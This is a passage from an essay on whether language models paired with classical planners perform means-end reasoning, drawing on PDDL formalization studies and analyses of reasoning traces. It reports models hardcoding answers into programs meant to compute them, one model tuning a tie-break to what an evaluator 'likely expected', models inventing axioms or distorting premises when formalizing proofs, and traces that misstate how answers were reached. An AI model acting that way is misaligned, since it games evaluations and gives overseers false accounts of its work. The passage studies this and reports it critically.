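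The direction of search matters more to whether a planner takes premises to support a conclusion. STRIPS keeps a list of subgoals, each of which is an attempt to make a useful operator applicable. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) trace an example in which the robot has to push an object. Getting to the object becomes a subgoal, which makes a "go to" operator relevant. STRIPS selects each operator because it passes a relevance test, and the record of the search shows what the operator was for, whereas the record of a breadth-first search shows only which state came from which. If anything inside a planner is comparable to taking premises to support a conclusion, it is the relevance test in STRIPS and the backward pass in FF.

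### The case for the solver

The strongest reason to place the inference in the solver is that, in the basic pipeline, the files contain no plan until the solver has run. The files do determine which sequences are plans, so one could object that the solver only makes explicit what the model wrote. But the premises of any deduction determine its conclusions in this way. Mathematicians still have to derive the theorems of arithmetic, for example, even though the axioms determine them.

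The difference between translating a problem and solving it is easy to see in large problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that for a fixed domain, the number of possible basic facts grows polynomially with the number of objects, while the number of states grows exponentially. The model has to write down the facts, and the planner has to search the states. In their tests with up to 100 blocks, the planner began to run out of time, so they compared the model's problem file with a correct one and counted a perfect match as an accurate plan. This is a sensible way to score translation, but when the planner couldn't finish, the file could be perfect even though neither the model nor the planner had worked out what to do first.

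Liu and colleagues ran two settings of Fast Downward on problem files written by GPT-4, with a time limit of 200 seconds. In a domain about mixing cocktails, the setting that guarantees a shortest plan solved 20% of the problems, while LAMA, which doesn't guarantee one, solved all of them. In a domain about changing tyres, the first setting solved 10% and LAMA solved 90%. GPT-4 had the same job under both settings, so the difference came from the way the solver searched.

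The solver's soundness also seems to support the view that it performs means-end inference. LAMA's first search applies an action only in a state where its preconditions hold, and stops with a plan only when the goal holds, so its plan is correct for the input file. The search is also complete, so if it runs out of states to explore, no plan exists. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that FF's main search, by contrast, can miss plans because it commits to promising moves and discards actions that look unhelpful. When that search fails, FF starts again with a complete one.

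However, soundness is a measure of how good the solver's derivations are, and something can make inferences without being sound. People often draw bad conclusions and overlook available means, and we still say that they were reasoning. The reason to attribute inference to the solver is instead that it gets its plan from the goal and the action descriptions.

### An end of its own?

A planner has no preference about whether the parcel arrives. If a user changes one line of the problem file, it will search for a plan that leaves the parcel at the depot instead. Once it has returned a plan, it does nothing more about the parcel, whatever happens on the road.

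Getting a goal from somebody else doesn't rule out means-end inference. Couriers get most of their ends from employers and customers, and adopt those ends as their own when they take on the job. A planner's goal also functions partly as an end while the planner is running, since it determines when the search can stop and, through the heuristic, which states to explore next.

An older approach to planning makes this reply look weaker. Before STRIPS, Cordell Green had used a theorem prover to make plans. To get a box to place *b*, his system would prove a statement of roughly this form:

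∃*s* At(box, *b*, *s*)

To prove that there is a state *s* in which the box is at *b*, the prover had to construct such a state from actions applied to the initial state, so the plan could be read off the proof. According to Nilsson and Fikes, the main problem with this approach was inefficiency, including the need to prove repeatedly that an action had left most things unchanged.

Green's prover answered a question about what is possible. We would not say that it had the box's being at *b* as an end, any more than a prover has the truth of a theorem as an end. Since a proof can yield the same plan as STRIPS, we can also read the goal line in a PDDL file as part of a question about which actions lead from the initial state to the goal state. This fits Anscombe's later view that practical and theoretical inference differ only in use. The solver satisfies the functional account because it represents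 the result and searches for ways to reach it, but the use that would make the result an objective lies outside the solver.

### Do the symbols mean anything to it?

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from his 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs", gives a reason to doubt that the solver understands the premises of a means-end inference, as well as the end. Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of rules in English for responding to Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that manipulating symbols according to a program is not enough to understand them.

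The argument seems to apply even better to a planner than to a program that converses. If we replaced `parcel1` with `x7` and `load` with `q2` throughout both files, the valid plans would be the same apart from the names. The files could just as well describe a nurse fetching a sample from a ward. Nothing in the planner connects `van1` to a van, so the planner doesn't seem to have information about vans.

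Despite this objection, the planner can still count as deriving its plan. A student can derive "some Fs are Hs" from "all Gs are Hs" and "some Fs are Gs" without knowing what the letters stand for. Searle could answer that the student at least understands "all" and "some", whereas the planner doesn't even understand `:precondition`. That answer is fair if derivation requires understanding. But if derivation requires only that the result depend systematically on the goal and the action descriptions, renaming the symbols helps to show that the planner meets this requirement, because the result depends on them in the same way whatever we call the parcel.

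The objection is stronger against the claim that the planner has means-end premises. `(parcel-at parcel1 shop)` stands for a fact about a parcel because of how things outside the planner produce and use it. An expert wrote the domain file with vans in mind, a model translated a request about a real parcel, and a driver will follow the plan. Shakey was connected more directly to its surroundings, through a camera and touch sensors. Searle thought that adding sensors would only give the program more symbols, while some of his critics thought that the whole room could understand Chinese even if the man did not.

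On a functional account, symbols can get their meaning from such connections, so the solver has means-end premises when it is part of a larger system. Taken alone, it has a formal structure that fits vans and parcels or nurses and samples equally well. Searle's argument cannot settle whether the solver or the model performs the inference, because he directed it at programs in general and a language model is also a program. Using it against the solver alone would require showing that symbols have meaning for the model in a way that they do not for the solver.

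### Does it adopt the plan?

A solver can return a plan without acting on it. Fikes and Nilsson asked readers to distinguish operators from the robot's routines. The planner applies operators to descriptions of the world, and only the routines make the robot, Shakey, do anything.

A solver has little commitment to the plans it finds. After LAMA finds one, for example, it starts again from the initial state and looks for a lower-cost plan, continuing until it has exhausted the possibilities or someone stops it. The earlier plan affects the later search only by setting the cost that a new plan must beat, so it is not a fixed point in Bratman's sense.

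Shakey had something closer to adoption in a separate program, the execution monitor. It computed which facts had to hold after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each action, it checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the facts needed for the last step were true, and so on back through the plan. This let it skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If it found no step it could resume from, it called for a new plan. Fikes and Nilsson explain that the monitor kept to the existing plan where possible because they assumed that replanning took a lot of computation, which is close to one of Bratman's reasons for having plans.

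The functional account requires only that a means be selected, so it supports the defense that the solver had already selected one and the monitor only makes further use of the plan. The defense fails for Aristotle, Anscombe, Broome and Bratman, who require the result to be an action or an intention. The solver's output is closer to the route that the courier works out as a training exercise.

### Which conditions the solver meets

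The five conditions therefore come out very differently for a classical planner, depending on the account:

| Account | End | Means-end premises | Derivation | Adoption | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | No, it wants nothing | Only as formal data | Yes | No | Not required |
| Anscombe | No | Only as formal data | Yes | No | No knowledge of what an action is for |
| Broome | No intention | No beliefs | Only the pattern, since no step seems right to it | No | Not required |
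| Bratman | No commitment | No beliefs | Yes | No | Not required |
| Boghossian, extended to means | No intention | No beliefs | Yes | No | No |
| Functional account | Yes | Yes, if a borrowed meaning is enough | Yes | Yes, by selecting a plan | Not required, or implicit in the rules |
| Dennett | Attributed | Attributed | Not required | Attributed | Not required |

Dennett's row needs a qualification. The intentional stance predicts a planner's behavior well if we treat the planner as trying to find a valid plan for the problem in its input file. If we treat it as trying to get a parcel delivered, we will wrongly expect it to respond when the van breaks down.

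The solver performs means-end inference on the functional account. On the more demanding accounts, it performs the derivation that such an inference needs, but it has the end and the premises only in a formal sense. The case for attributing the derivation to the solver is strong in the basic pipeline, where the model writes the files without working out a plan, but it covers only what happens after the specification exists.

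## How much of the reasoning goes into writing the specification?

Before a solver can search for a plan, the model has to translate a request such as "please get the parcel to my home" into formal statements about goals, places and actions. It might only be transcribing the request, as a clerk copies an order onto a form. Or it might be doing some of a courier's reasoning, since a courier also has to know what the customer wants, where the parcel is and what loading requires.

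Liu and colleagues took roughly the first view in 2023. They treated PDDL as another language and writing a problem file as essentially a "machine translation" task. They gave the model this job because they thought language models were bad at planning and good at translating. On this view, the model contributes no more to the inference than a human translator who puts a French customer's request into English for the courier.

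The comparison fits some parts of the specification much better than others.

### The goal

Writing the goal for the parcel is close to copying the instruction. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 instructions that named every block and its position, 98.7% of the goals it wrote met their strict criteria. When instructions are vaguer, the model has to fill in the missing details. To write a goal for "make a tomato sandwich", it has to know that the tomato goes in slices between two pieces of bread.

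The tomato's being between slices of bread is part of what a tomato sandwich is, not a cause of there being one. Specifying it can look like working out a means, because people make the sandwich by putting the tomato there. In the 1970s, the philosopher David Wiggins argued that much practical deliberation consists of working out what would count as achieving a vague end. So a model that fills in a vague goal may be doing real practical thinking that the solver has no part in. It still isn't selecting a means, because it produces a clearer description of the result rather than an action.

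A model can write a good goal without being able to plan for it. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from employees of their planning company, more than half of them from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the 90 could be written as PDDL goals in the domain provided, and for the other half the right response was to say that this was impossible. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly. The prompt contained only the domain file, a list of objects and the tester's request. Balyo and colleagues had removed the initial state after finding that long lists of starting facts made the answers worse. Without the initial state, the models couldn't work out what to do first.

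The task did require some understanding of the domain file. In a domain for a shooting game, "Eliminate bot b1" can become a goal, but "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" cannot. A PDDL goal describes a final state, and presumably nothing in that domain records which weapon eliminated the bot. To notice the problem, the model has to compare the tester's request with the states that the actions can produce. With an early version of the prompt, models often wrote a goal anyway. Balyo and colleagues reduced these errors by adding examples of reasons for refusing, but each model still made two to four. Such a mistake can leave the solver to choose means that the tester had already specified. If the tester asks for a shotgun and the model writes a goal that mentions only the bot, the solver may pick another weapon.

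A correct goal is also weak evidence that the model understands the terms in it. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 yes-or-no questions about its Blocksworld files, such as whether one block was on another. Even when it had written correct goals, it answered only about 40% to 60% of the questions correctly, roughly the same as guessing. They concluded that it was relying on its skill with language and on the example in the prompt. When asked to "Put a sliced plate on the table", it wrote a goal with a sliced plate in it, but it answered "No" when asked whether a plate can be sliced. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the case is still useful because the model had the relevant information and its translation didn't depend on it.

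### The starting situation

On 20 tasks in each of seven domains, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write problem files for the planner and, separately, plans of its own. The table gives the percentage of tasks with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest, and uses the more successful of the two planner settings:

| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan, with an example | GPT-4 writes the problem file, no example | GPT-4 writes the problem file, with an example |
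|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15 | 0 | 90 |
| Storage (moving crates) | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Termes (building towers) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first and last columns supports the translation view, since GPT-4 could describe many problems that it couldn't solve. In one five-block problem, its own plan put block 3 on block 5 and later put block 2 there too, which the rules forbid. When it had an example to follow, it wrote an accurate file for the same problem, and the planner found a twelve-step solution. All of the planner's successful plans in Blocksworld were the shortest possible.

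The column of zeros may reflect unfamiliar vocabulary more than a failure to understand the problems. The prompt that Liu and colleagues print contains no domain file, so without an example GPT-4 had to guess which terms the planner would recognize. It wrote `(empty)` where the domain used `(arm-empty)`. The example seems to have taught it mainly vocabulary, although its attempt without the example also left out that one of the blocks was on the table.

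Most of the remaining failures came from omissions. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out the facts that connect one tile to the next, which is like leaving out a road in the delivery problem. The file needs only the facts that the actions depend on. It must include the connections between tiles because the robots move along them, but a delivery problem can leave out the colour of the van. The expert who chose the terms in the domain file had already decided which kinds of facts to include, and the model only had to fill them in.

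Filling them in can take some inference. If a user says that a yellow block is on a green one and mentions nothing above it, the writer has to conclude that the yellow block is "clear", which it must be for the robot arm to lift it. Huang and Zhang found that models often omit this fact when the description doesn't state it. But the fact is about the current state of the blocks, and a writer who infers it hasn't yet decided to do anything.

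The gap that Jiang and colleagues describe between the number of facts and the number of states is a formal reason for separating this job from planning. Suppose that there are *n* objects and that each basic fact relates *r* of them. Then

|*F*<sub>n</sub>| = Θ(*n*<sup>r</sup>) and |*S*<sub>n</sub>| = 2<sup>|*F*<sub>n</sub>|</sup>

where *F*<sub>n</sub> is the set of basic facts that might hold, *S*<sub>n</sub> is the set of states, and Θ means "grows in proportion to". With three places and *n* parcels, the delivery problem has 4*n* + 3 facts that can change: three possible locations for the van, three for each parcel, and one more for each parcel's being in the van. For ten parcels, that is 43 facts. The initial state lists only the eleven that are true at the start, along with six facts about roads. The second formula gives too many states, because it counts impossible combinations such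 as a van in two places at once, but the true number also grows exponentially. Each further parcel adds one line to the initial state and multiplies the number of states by four.

So a writer can produce the file without searching the states. The search itself can be easy, since a courier can deliver ten parcels one at a time by a simple routine. The comparison takes the domain file as given, so it leaves out the work of writing the actions.

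Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which planning could hardly have played any part. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote only 30% of the problem files correctly when there were 100 blocks. The researchers then gave the model one sentence of each description at a time, together with the rules of the domain. The model wrote one line for each sentence, a script combined the lines, and accuracy rose to 100%. When the model wrote that one block was on another, its input didn't include the rest of the situation. The line therefore can't have come from a plan, and "translation" is a fair description of how the model wrote files like these.

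The method works because each sentence corresponds to one line of the file. People often describe things more briefly. A warehouse manager might say that there are 10,000 boxes and the even-numbered ones are in a single stack, which takes thousands of lines in PDDL. Jiang and colleagues call these "unraveling problems". In their solution, higher-order formalizing, the model writes a short Python program that generates the problem file. Unlike the programs that Silver and colleagues asked for, this one leaves the plan to the planner.

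Writing such a program takes reasoning. In a domain about serving sandwiches, the model had to work out which children were waiting at which table. Qwen once divided them into consecutive groups starting with the first child, but the first child belonged with the last few. This was a mistake about a pattern in the starting situation, not about how to make or serve a sandwich.

The evidence is less clear on how much the best models need this help. According to the paper's introduction, they lose more than half their accuracy on large problems when they write the file directly. But in the results, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored 80% and 90% on problems with 300 children, though neither could complete those with 1,000.

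### What actions require and cause

The facts in the problem file matter to a delivery, since a van can't drive from the shop to the home without a road. But only the domain file connects actions with results, as its definition of "load" does, so a model that writes the domain file supplies the central means-end premises.

If the model leaves out the precondition that the van be present, the definition looks like this:

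```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - parcel ?v - van ?l - place)
  :precondition (parcel-at ?p ?l)
  :effect       (and (parcel-in ?p ?v)
                     (not (parcel-at ?p ?l))))
```

The resulting three-step plan goes wrong at its first step, but only in the real world:

| Step | In the solver's model of the world | In the real world |
|---|---|---|
| `(load parcel1 van1 shop)` | The parcel is at the shop, so loading is possible. The parcel is now in the van. | The van is still at the depot, so nobody can load anything into it. |
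| `(drive van1 depot home)` | The van arrives with the parcel. | The van arrives empty. |
| `(unload parcel1 van1 home)` | The parcel is at the home, so the goal holds. | There is nothing to unload. |

The plan is valid for the file but useless to the customer. The original four-step plan is also valid, because removing a precondition never rules out a plan. A planner that accepts any solution might return the original plan, in which case the parcel would arrive and nobody would notice the missing precondition. A planner with the stronger guarantee of returning the shortest plan will always return the useless one, because it is shorter.

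Restoring the missing precondition would fix the problem, but replacing this planner with one that guarantees the shortest plan would not. The error is therefore in the premise the model supplied, not in the solver's derivation. Similarly, a courier who believed she could load parcels remotely might reason correctly from that belief and still arrive at the customer's with an empty van. Who is responsible for the mistake is a separate question, especially if the user never said that the van had to be with the parcels.

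But that possibility is a problem for the translation view. If the user's description left out the precondition, a faithful translation would leave it out too, just as someone translating a manual with a missing step would normally reproduce the gap. We call the file faulty because we judge it by how vans work. If the company's vans carried drones that fetched parcels from across town, the same file would be accurate and the three-step plan would succeed. Because a domain file has to match the world, a model that writes a correct one from an incomplete description must add something that the description didn't contain.

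A defender of the translation view could reply that human translators also rely on what they know about the world. Xie and colleagues similarly say that good translation needs context and prior knowledge. That is true, but if translating can include adding facts about what causes what, then calling the model a translator no longer shows that it contributes only language.

### Copied and supplied premises

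Whether a model has to add these facts depends on the description it receives, and Huang and Zhang tested three styles of description. The first lists every precondition and effect in something close to PDDL. The second gives the rules in ordinary sentences, for example that the robot can pick up a block only if its hand is empty. The third sounds like a person explaining a game and leaves out much of this detail. The models wrote both files for 100 problems in each style, without worked examples. A validator tested each plan against a correct specification that the models had not seen.

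The table gives results for GPT-4o in Blocksworld and for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and airplane:

| Description | GPT-4o, Blocksworld: plans found | GPT-4o, Blocksworld: plans correct | DeepSeek-R1, Logistics: plans found | DeepSeek-R1, Logistics: plans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every precondition and effect listed | 89 | 89 | 64 | 64 |
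| Rules in ordinary sentences | 77 | 67 | 73 | 73 |
| Natural | 64 | 60 | 51 | 9 |

When the Logistics descriptions contained the rules, every plan the planner found from DeepSeek-R1's files was correct. With natural descriptions, the planner found 51 plans, and 42 of them failed. Like the hypothetical three-step delivery, each of those 42 solved the problem in the file but not the one the user had described.

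Some of the 42 may have failed because of a wrong goal or initial state, but Huang and Zhang don't break down DeepSeek-R1's errors. They examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on the same natural descriptions. Seventeen had wrong preconditions and nine had wrong effects, but 19 also had errors in the problem file. Faulty means-end premises were therefore common in that sample, though seldom the only fault.

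In Blocksworld, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 still produced 81 correct plans from natural descriptions, against 84 when the description listed everything. Of 20 failures by GPT-4o, 18 had errors in the problem file and only two in the domain file. But Blocksworld has been a standard example in planning for decades, and the models may simply remember its domain file, so these results don't show that they understand what happens when someone lifts a block.

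Replacing the names with unrelated words makes remembering harder. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, the actions include "attack" and "feast", and "craves" replaces "is on top of". When GPT-4o wrote plans directly, none were correct, but its specifications led to correct plans in 70 of 100 cases. Specifications from Gemma 2, a much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, led to correct plans in 98.

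Huang and Zhang used only the most explicit style for this version, and they probably had little choice. Nobody knows what one object needs before it can "feast" from another, so readers couldn't fill any gaps in the description. The models could succeed by copying the rules into a new notation. A model that does this produces correct premises about what each action brings about, but has no more information than the planner about what the actions are.

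Gemma's results also show that a model can reproduce stated premises without being able to supply them itself. Gemma wrote 98 good specifications for meaningless actions but none for natural descriptions of ordinary blocks. All 20 failures in the sample had errors in the domain file and only three had syntax errors, so syntax was not the main obstacle.

The premises can come from a person or from the model, even when the model writes every line of the domain file. An expert might list each precondition and effect for the model to encode, while a user might say only that the robot can stack blocks, leaving the model to supply what stacking requires.

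### One more rule

A remembered domain file is not much use when the rules change. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence restrictions to problems about blocks and about finding a coin in a house. One restriction was that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. Accuracy often fell by half, and it fell by about 30% even for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models.

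Restrictions like this rarely translate into a single line. Suppose the customer adds, "Don't take my parcel back through the depot." The writer could introduce a new fact, `(van-empty ?v)`, have loading remove it and unloading restore it, and require it for any drive to the depot. This changes all three actions. To check the change, the writer has to consider which sequences of actions the new rules would allow, and whether the van can still reach the shop and then the home. This is probably the closest that writing a specification comes to planning. A later version of PDDL has a notation for some restrictions, but the models did worse with it, largely because they made more syntax errors.

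Huang and colleagues also tried the restrictions on blocks with meaningless names. The models again wrote good specifications when there were no restrictions, but adding restrictions cut accuracy by two thirds or more for all four models tested. One would expect this if the models had been copying the rules and couldn't rework them. However, the restrictions also made the models worse at writing plans directly, so part of the drop may only reflect harder problems.

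The comparison with direct planning undermines the original argument for dividing the work between model and solver. Liu and colleagues had the model do the translation because models did that part well. In these newer tests, models were generally better at writing plans than at writing specifications, with or without restrictions. The exceptions were unrestricted problems with 50 blocks or unfamiliar names, where writing specifications still worked better. It would be odd for strong reasoning models to do worse at writing specifications than at planning if writing them were only the easy, linguistic part of the job.

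### What a correct specification leaves open

When a model writes a correct domain file from an everyday description of an unfamiliar setting, it uses some knowledge of what actions require and cause. A courier uses the same knowledge when she decides to drive to the shop. The natural Logistics descriptions test this better than Blocksworld does, and a setting with unusual rules, such as vans that collect parcels by drone, would test it better still. A model that had only memorized a typical delivery domain would presumably still require the van to be at the shop to collect a parcel.

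Even in the best case, though, writing premises differs from using them to choose a means. Deriving a means from an end requires that a relevant change in the end would change the result. The definition of "load" should be the same whether the customer wants the parcel at home, at the depot or left where it is, and the initial state doesn't depend on the end either. The goal line does, but it states the end without selecting a way to achieve it. Restrictions complicate this because they make the action definitions depend on what the user asked for. They still only narrow the range of acceptable plans, and the solver chooses among them.

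A model can write the whole specification without performing means-end inference, even if it supplies most of the knowledge that the inference needs. It may instead work out the plan while writing, and the finished files would be the same. Determining whether it did so requires looking at what the model does before it writes them.

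## Does the model work out the plan while it translates?

Reasoning models leave a record of what they do before they write the files. Before specifying the delivery problem, a model might write, "The parcel is at the shop, so the van should go there first, load it and take the direct road to the home." A model that writes this seems to have made the courier's inference before the solver receives any input.

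Passages like this are common, at least in related kinds of problem. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compares asking a model to solve scheduling tasks and logic puzzles with asking it to write a program that solves them. The researchers read 160 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 produced before writing a program. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about the code. In many of the others, the model searched for the solution itself, trying options and backtracking, before writing a program to do the same search. Sometimes the program contained only the answer, with no constraints or search.

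They thought this was probably because reasoning models are trained to work towards solutions, and so do it even when asked for a program. They also suspected that this made the programs worse, since the reasoning models usually scored higher when they answered directly. They tested this suspicion in their next study, and the results didn't support it.

### How much solving the traces contain

In the later study, Amonkar and colleagues classify a passage as solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns of a problem, such as who sits in which chair in a seating puzzle or which action comes next in a planning problem. "The van should go to the shop first" qualifies, but "Loading requires the van to be where the parcel is" does not, because it states a rule without deciding on any action. Restating the request and designing the file don't count either.

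The researchers took 100 problems from each of four benchmarks: finding a free slot in several calendars, planning a day of meetings across a city, logic-grid puzzles, and Blocksworld with extra restrictions. They needed complete reasoning traces, so they could not use closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose makers release at most a summary. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote two programs for every problem: an imperative one in Python and a declarative one, in PDDL for Blocksworld and in the language of Z3, a general constraint solver, for the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one program per problem, bringing the total to 2,000. Another model, Gemma 4, then labelled the traces paragraph by paragraph. Its labels matched a person's independent labels on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

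Solver-like behavior appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In 77% of the traces, the solver-like passages contained a complete answer by themselves. The Python and Z3 prompts had included an instruction to write a program "rather than solving it yourself in prose". Stronger warnings, with worked examples of what to avoid, reduced the behavior by only about a quarter.

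So a model instructed to translate will often also derive a solution from the stated goal and facts, as the derivation condition requires. Whether this derivation affects the system's output depends on the program that runs next.

### Which derivation produces the output?

Of the 2,000 programs, 1,791 ran and printed something. Amonkar and colleagues sorted them by how much of the trace's answer the program takes over without computing it. The last column of this table applies their categories to the question of where the derivation takes place:

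| Kind of program | Number | What the program does | Where the derivation of the output takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | Prints the answer from the trace | In the model |
| Partly fixed | 88 | Computes an answer, with some decisions from the trace built in | Partly in the model, partly in the solver or the running program |
| Steered | 28 | Searches all the options, but in an order or with a tie-break that favours the trace's answer | In the solver or the running program, although the model settles which valid answer comes out |
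| Independent | 1,628 | Searches without using the trace's answer | In the solver or the running program |

The hardcoded programs are the easiest to classify. One prints a list of sentences about waiting until 10:58, travelling for 17 minutes and meeting Robert at 11:15. GPT-OSS had already worked out those times in its trace, and the interpreter added nothing to the plan. GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hardcoded programs, 40 of them for the meeting problems.

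A partly fixed program for the same kind of problem might compute the arrival times but visit the friends in an order the model chose beforehand. Choosing the order is most of the planning for a courier with several stops, so here the model has done a substantial part of the derivation. When the researchers warned GPT-OSS against hardcoding, its hardcoded meeting programs almost disappeared, but the number of partly fixed ones hardly changed. The model now encoded the problem properly but still built in an order from the trace.

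Steering is a subtler case. In one meeting problem, Qwen could choose among many valid schedules. It guessed in its trace which one was "likely expected", then wrote a tie-break that made the search return an early departure and an early meeting. The search established that this schedule would work, but it would have established the same for many others, and the system returned this one because of the tie-break. As with the man who could get his vitamin X from tripe or from a pill, the end left several means open, so the choice had to depend on something else. Here it apparently depended on a guess about what an evaluator wanted, which has no bearing on how to meet a friend.

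Independent programs make up 91% of the total, and they usually repeat work that the model has already done. Where the trace contained a complete answer and an independent program printed one, the two matched exactly in 1,027 of 1,174 cases. Similarly, the courier might work out a route in her head, then type the addresses into a navigation device and follow its directions. She and the device derive the same route, but she drives to the shop because of the device's directions, so she would still arrive if she had made a mistake in her head.

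In such a case the model does derive a plan, but nothing in the system acts on it. On the functional account, which requires only that a means be selected, the model has performed means-end inference. Accounts that require the means to be adopted would, for that reason, treat the plan like the route the courier works out as a training exercise.

Mistakes in the trace help to separate the two derivations. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs was right, and only one of the 13 partly fixed ones was. Of the 84 independent programs, 32% were right and so corrected the model's answer, but another 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace. A shared misreading could explain many of these, since a model that copies a busy period incorrectly will get both its own solution and its program wrong. In the earlier study, Amonkar and colleagues examined a sample of Qwen3's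 programs and found that nearly all the semantic errors were wrongly stated constraints. If a shared misreading was not the cause, the labels may have missed some influence of the trace on the program.

An example that the researchers print in full suggests that the model can work out the plan while it translates. Frank does not want to meet after 9:30, and GPT-OSS did not settle at first whether the meeting had to start or finish by then. It worked out that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only free slot. Later in the trace, it decided to require the meeting to finish by 9:30, mentioning the unique solution it had already found. The program is labeled "independent" because it searches every possible slot. The answer is also the same on either reading. Even so, the solution in the trace seems to have helped the model choose how to state a constraint, and in another problem such a choice could determine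 what the solver finds.

At the extreme, a model could decide on an answer and then write premises that yield it. The solver's derivation would be valid, but the model would already have chosen the answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for this in logic problems, where models had to translate English premises into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or refute a conclusion. Models that did both at once rarely distorted the premises, even under conditions designed to encourage it. When the researchers separated the two tasks, GPT-5 sometimes made up axioms while proving, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated premises while formalizing. The study tested proofs rather than plans, but its results give some reason to think that most specifications are honest attempts to describe the problem.

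### The traces behind PDDL files

Most of these figures come from Python and Z3, whereas the delivery system uses PDDL. The behavior was much rarer for Blocksworld in PDDL, where 51% of the traces contained some of it and it made up 4% of the text on average. The two models that wrote both kinds of program devoted 16 percentage points more of the trace to it in Python than in PDDL on the same problems.

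The models varied widely around this average. GPT-OSS showed solver-like behavior in only 7 of its 100 PDDL traces, with an average of 22 solver-like tokens per trace. Its PDDL files still led to correct results for 52 problems, compared with 34 when it wrote Python and had to provide the plan or the search itself. These results suggest that a model can write a working specification with almost no visible planning.

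DeepSeek showed the behavior in 84 of its 100 PDDL traces and reached a complete plan in 38. The researchers could compare the model's plan with the planner's in 28 of those, and the two differed in 18. Only 4 of the 27 model plans that a validator could check were wrong. Blocksworld problems usually have more than one solution, and the model and the planner had often found different ones. In the 18 cases where the plans differed, the system's final plan was not the one in the trace, so the planner must have derived it separately.

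None of the PDDL specifications was hardcoded, although one could be. The labelling instructions describe a hardcoded domain file as one with extra facts that count steps, so that only one sequence of actions is possible. For the delivery, "drive to the shop" could require the fact that this is step one, "load" the fact that this is step two, and so on. The planner would run its usual search, and its plan would follow from the file, but the model would already have written the plan into the file. If the file already contains the plan, the planner's search is therefore not good evidence that the planner derived it.

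A few PDDL specifications were partly fixed. One example in the instructions is a rule that the blocks numbered with multiples of three must form one tower in ascending order. The model works out which blocks those are and writes the finished tower into the goal. Like spelling out what a tomato sandwich is, this makes the end more definite, but the planner still has to find the moves.

Differences between the prompts complicate the comparison of PDDL with Python. The PDDL prompt included a reference problem file, which left the model mainly with the domain file to write, and this may account for part of the difference in results. But the PDDL prompt also lacked the instruction against solving the problem in prose. The comparison between Python and Z3 is fairer and shows a difference in the same direction. In the meeting problems, a Python program has to search through possible orders of visits,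 while Z3 does that search itself. On average, 38% of a Python trace for these problems was solver-like, compared with about 18% of a Z3 trace. Models apparently do more of the solving when their program has to contain the search.

### Taking the values away

The model's own solution might be useless, since the program usually recomputes the answer. But working through the problem might still help the model encode it. Amonkar and colleagues tested this by making the problem almost impossible to solve in the trace.

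In one experiment, placeholders replaced the names and times in each calendar and meeting problem. The model read that Person2 is busy from T3 to T2, for example, rather than that Nicole is busy from 9:00 to 10:30. The times were numbered at random, so the model couldn't use the numbers to put them in order, and it couldn't tell which slots were free. It had to write a program using the placeholders, and a script supplied the real names and times only when the program ran.

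Solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. GPT-OSS improved most on the meeting problems in Python, from 66% to 82%, partly because it could no longer copy mistaken answers from its traces into its programs. For these tasks, then, the model didn't need to derive the solution in order to write a program that finds it. Results on the original, unaltered problems support this: among attempts at the same problem, those with more solver-like text were neither more nor less accurate. The one small exception was that programs crashed more often when the trace contained no solving. The researchers could not rule out that working through a problem helps a model write code that runs.

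Placeholders also rule out a possibility that reading traces leaves open, that the model solved the problem without writing anything down. A model can't find a free slot from times it never received. Jiang and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method has the same advantage, because the model wrote each line of a Blocksworld file without seeing the rest of the situation.

The experiment tested two models on two kinds of problem and did not include PDDL. A PDDL version about deliveries might hide the map. The model would write the domain file and the goal, and a script would add the list of roads just before the planner started. The model then couldn't know whether to send the van straight home from the shop or back through the depot. It could still reason that the van has to go wherever the parcel is, load it, and go on to wherever the customer lives, which is means-end reasoning about deliveries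 in general. In the actual experiment, choosing among placeholders counted as solver-like reasoning, and only 15% of the traces contained any solver-like reasoning. But a model that writes a search procedure in Python has still thought about how to find solutions, whatever the values turn out to be.

### Reading a trace as evidence

Where researchers haven't hidden anything, they have to rely on the trace, an imperfect record of the computation behind the output. Amonkar and colleagues cite studies in which models didn't mention hints that had swayed their answers, or justified their answers after the fact. In a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, models kept their answers even when the researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupted it. All these studies concern models that solve problems themselves, but a trace can presumably also misrepresent how a model arrived at a specification.

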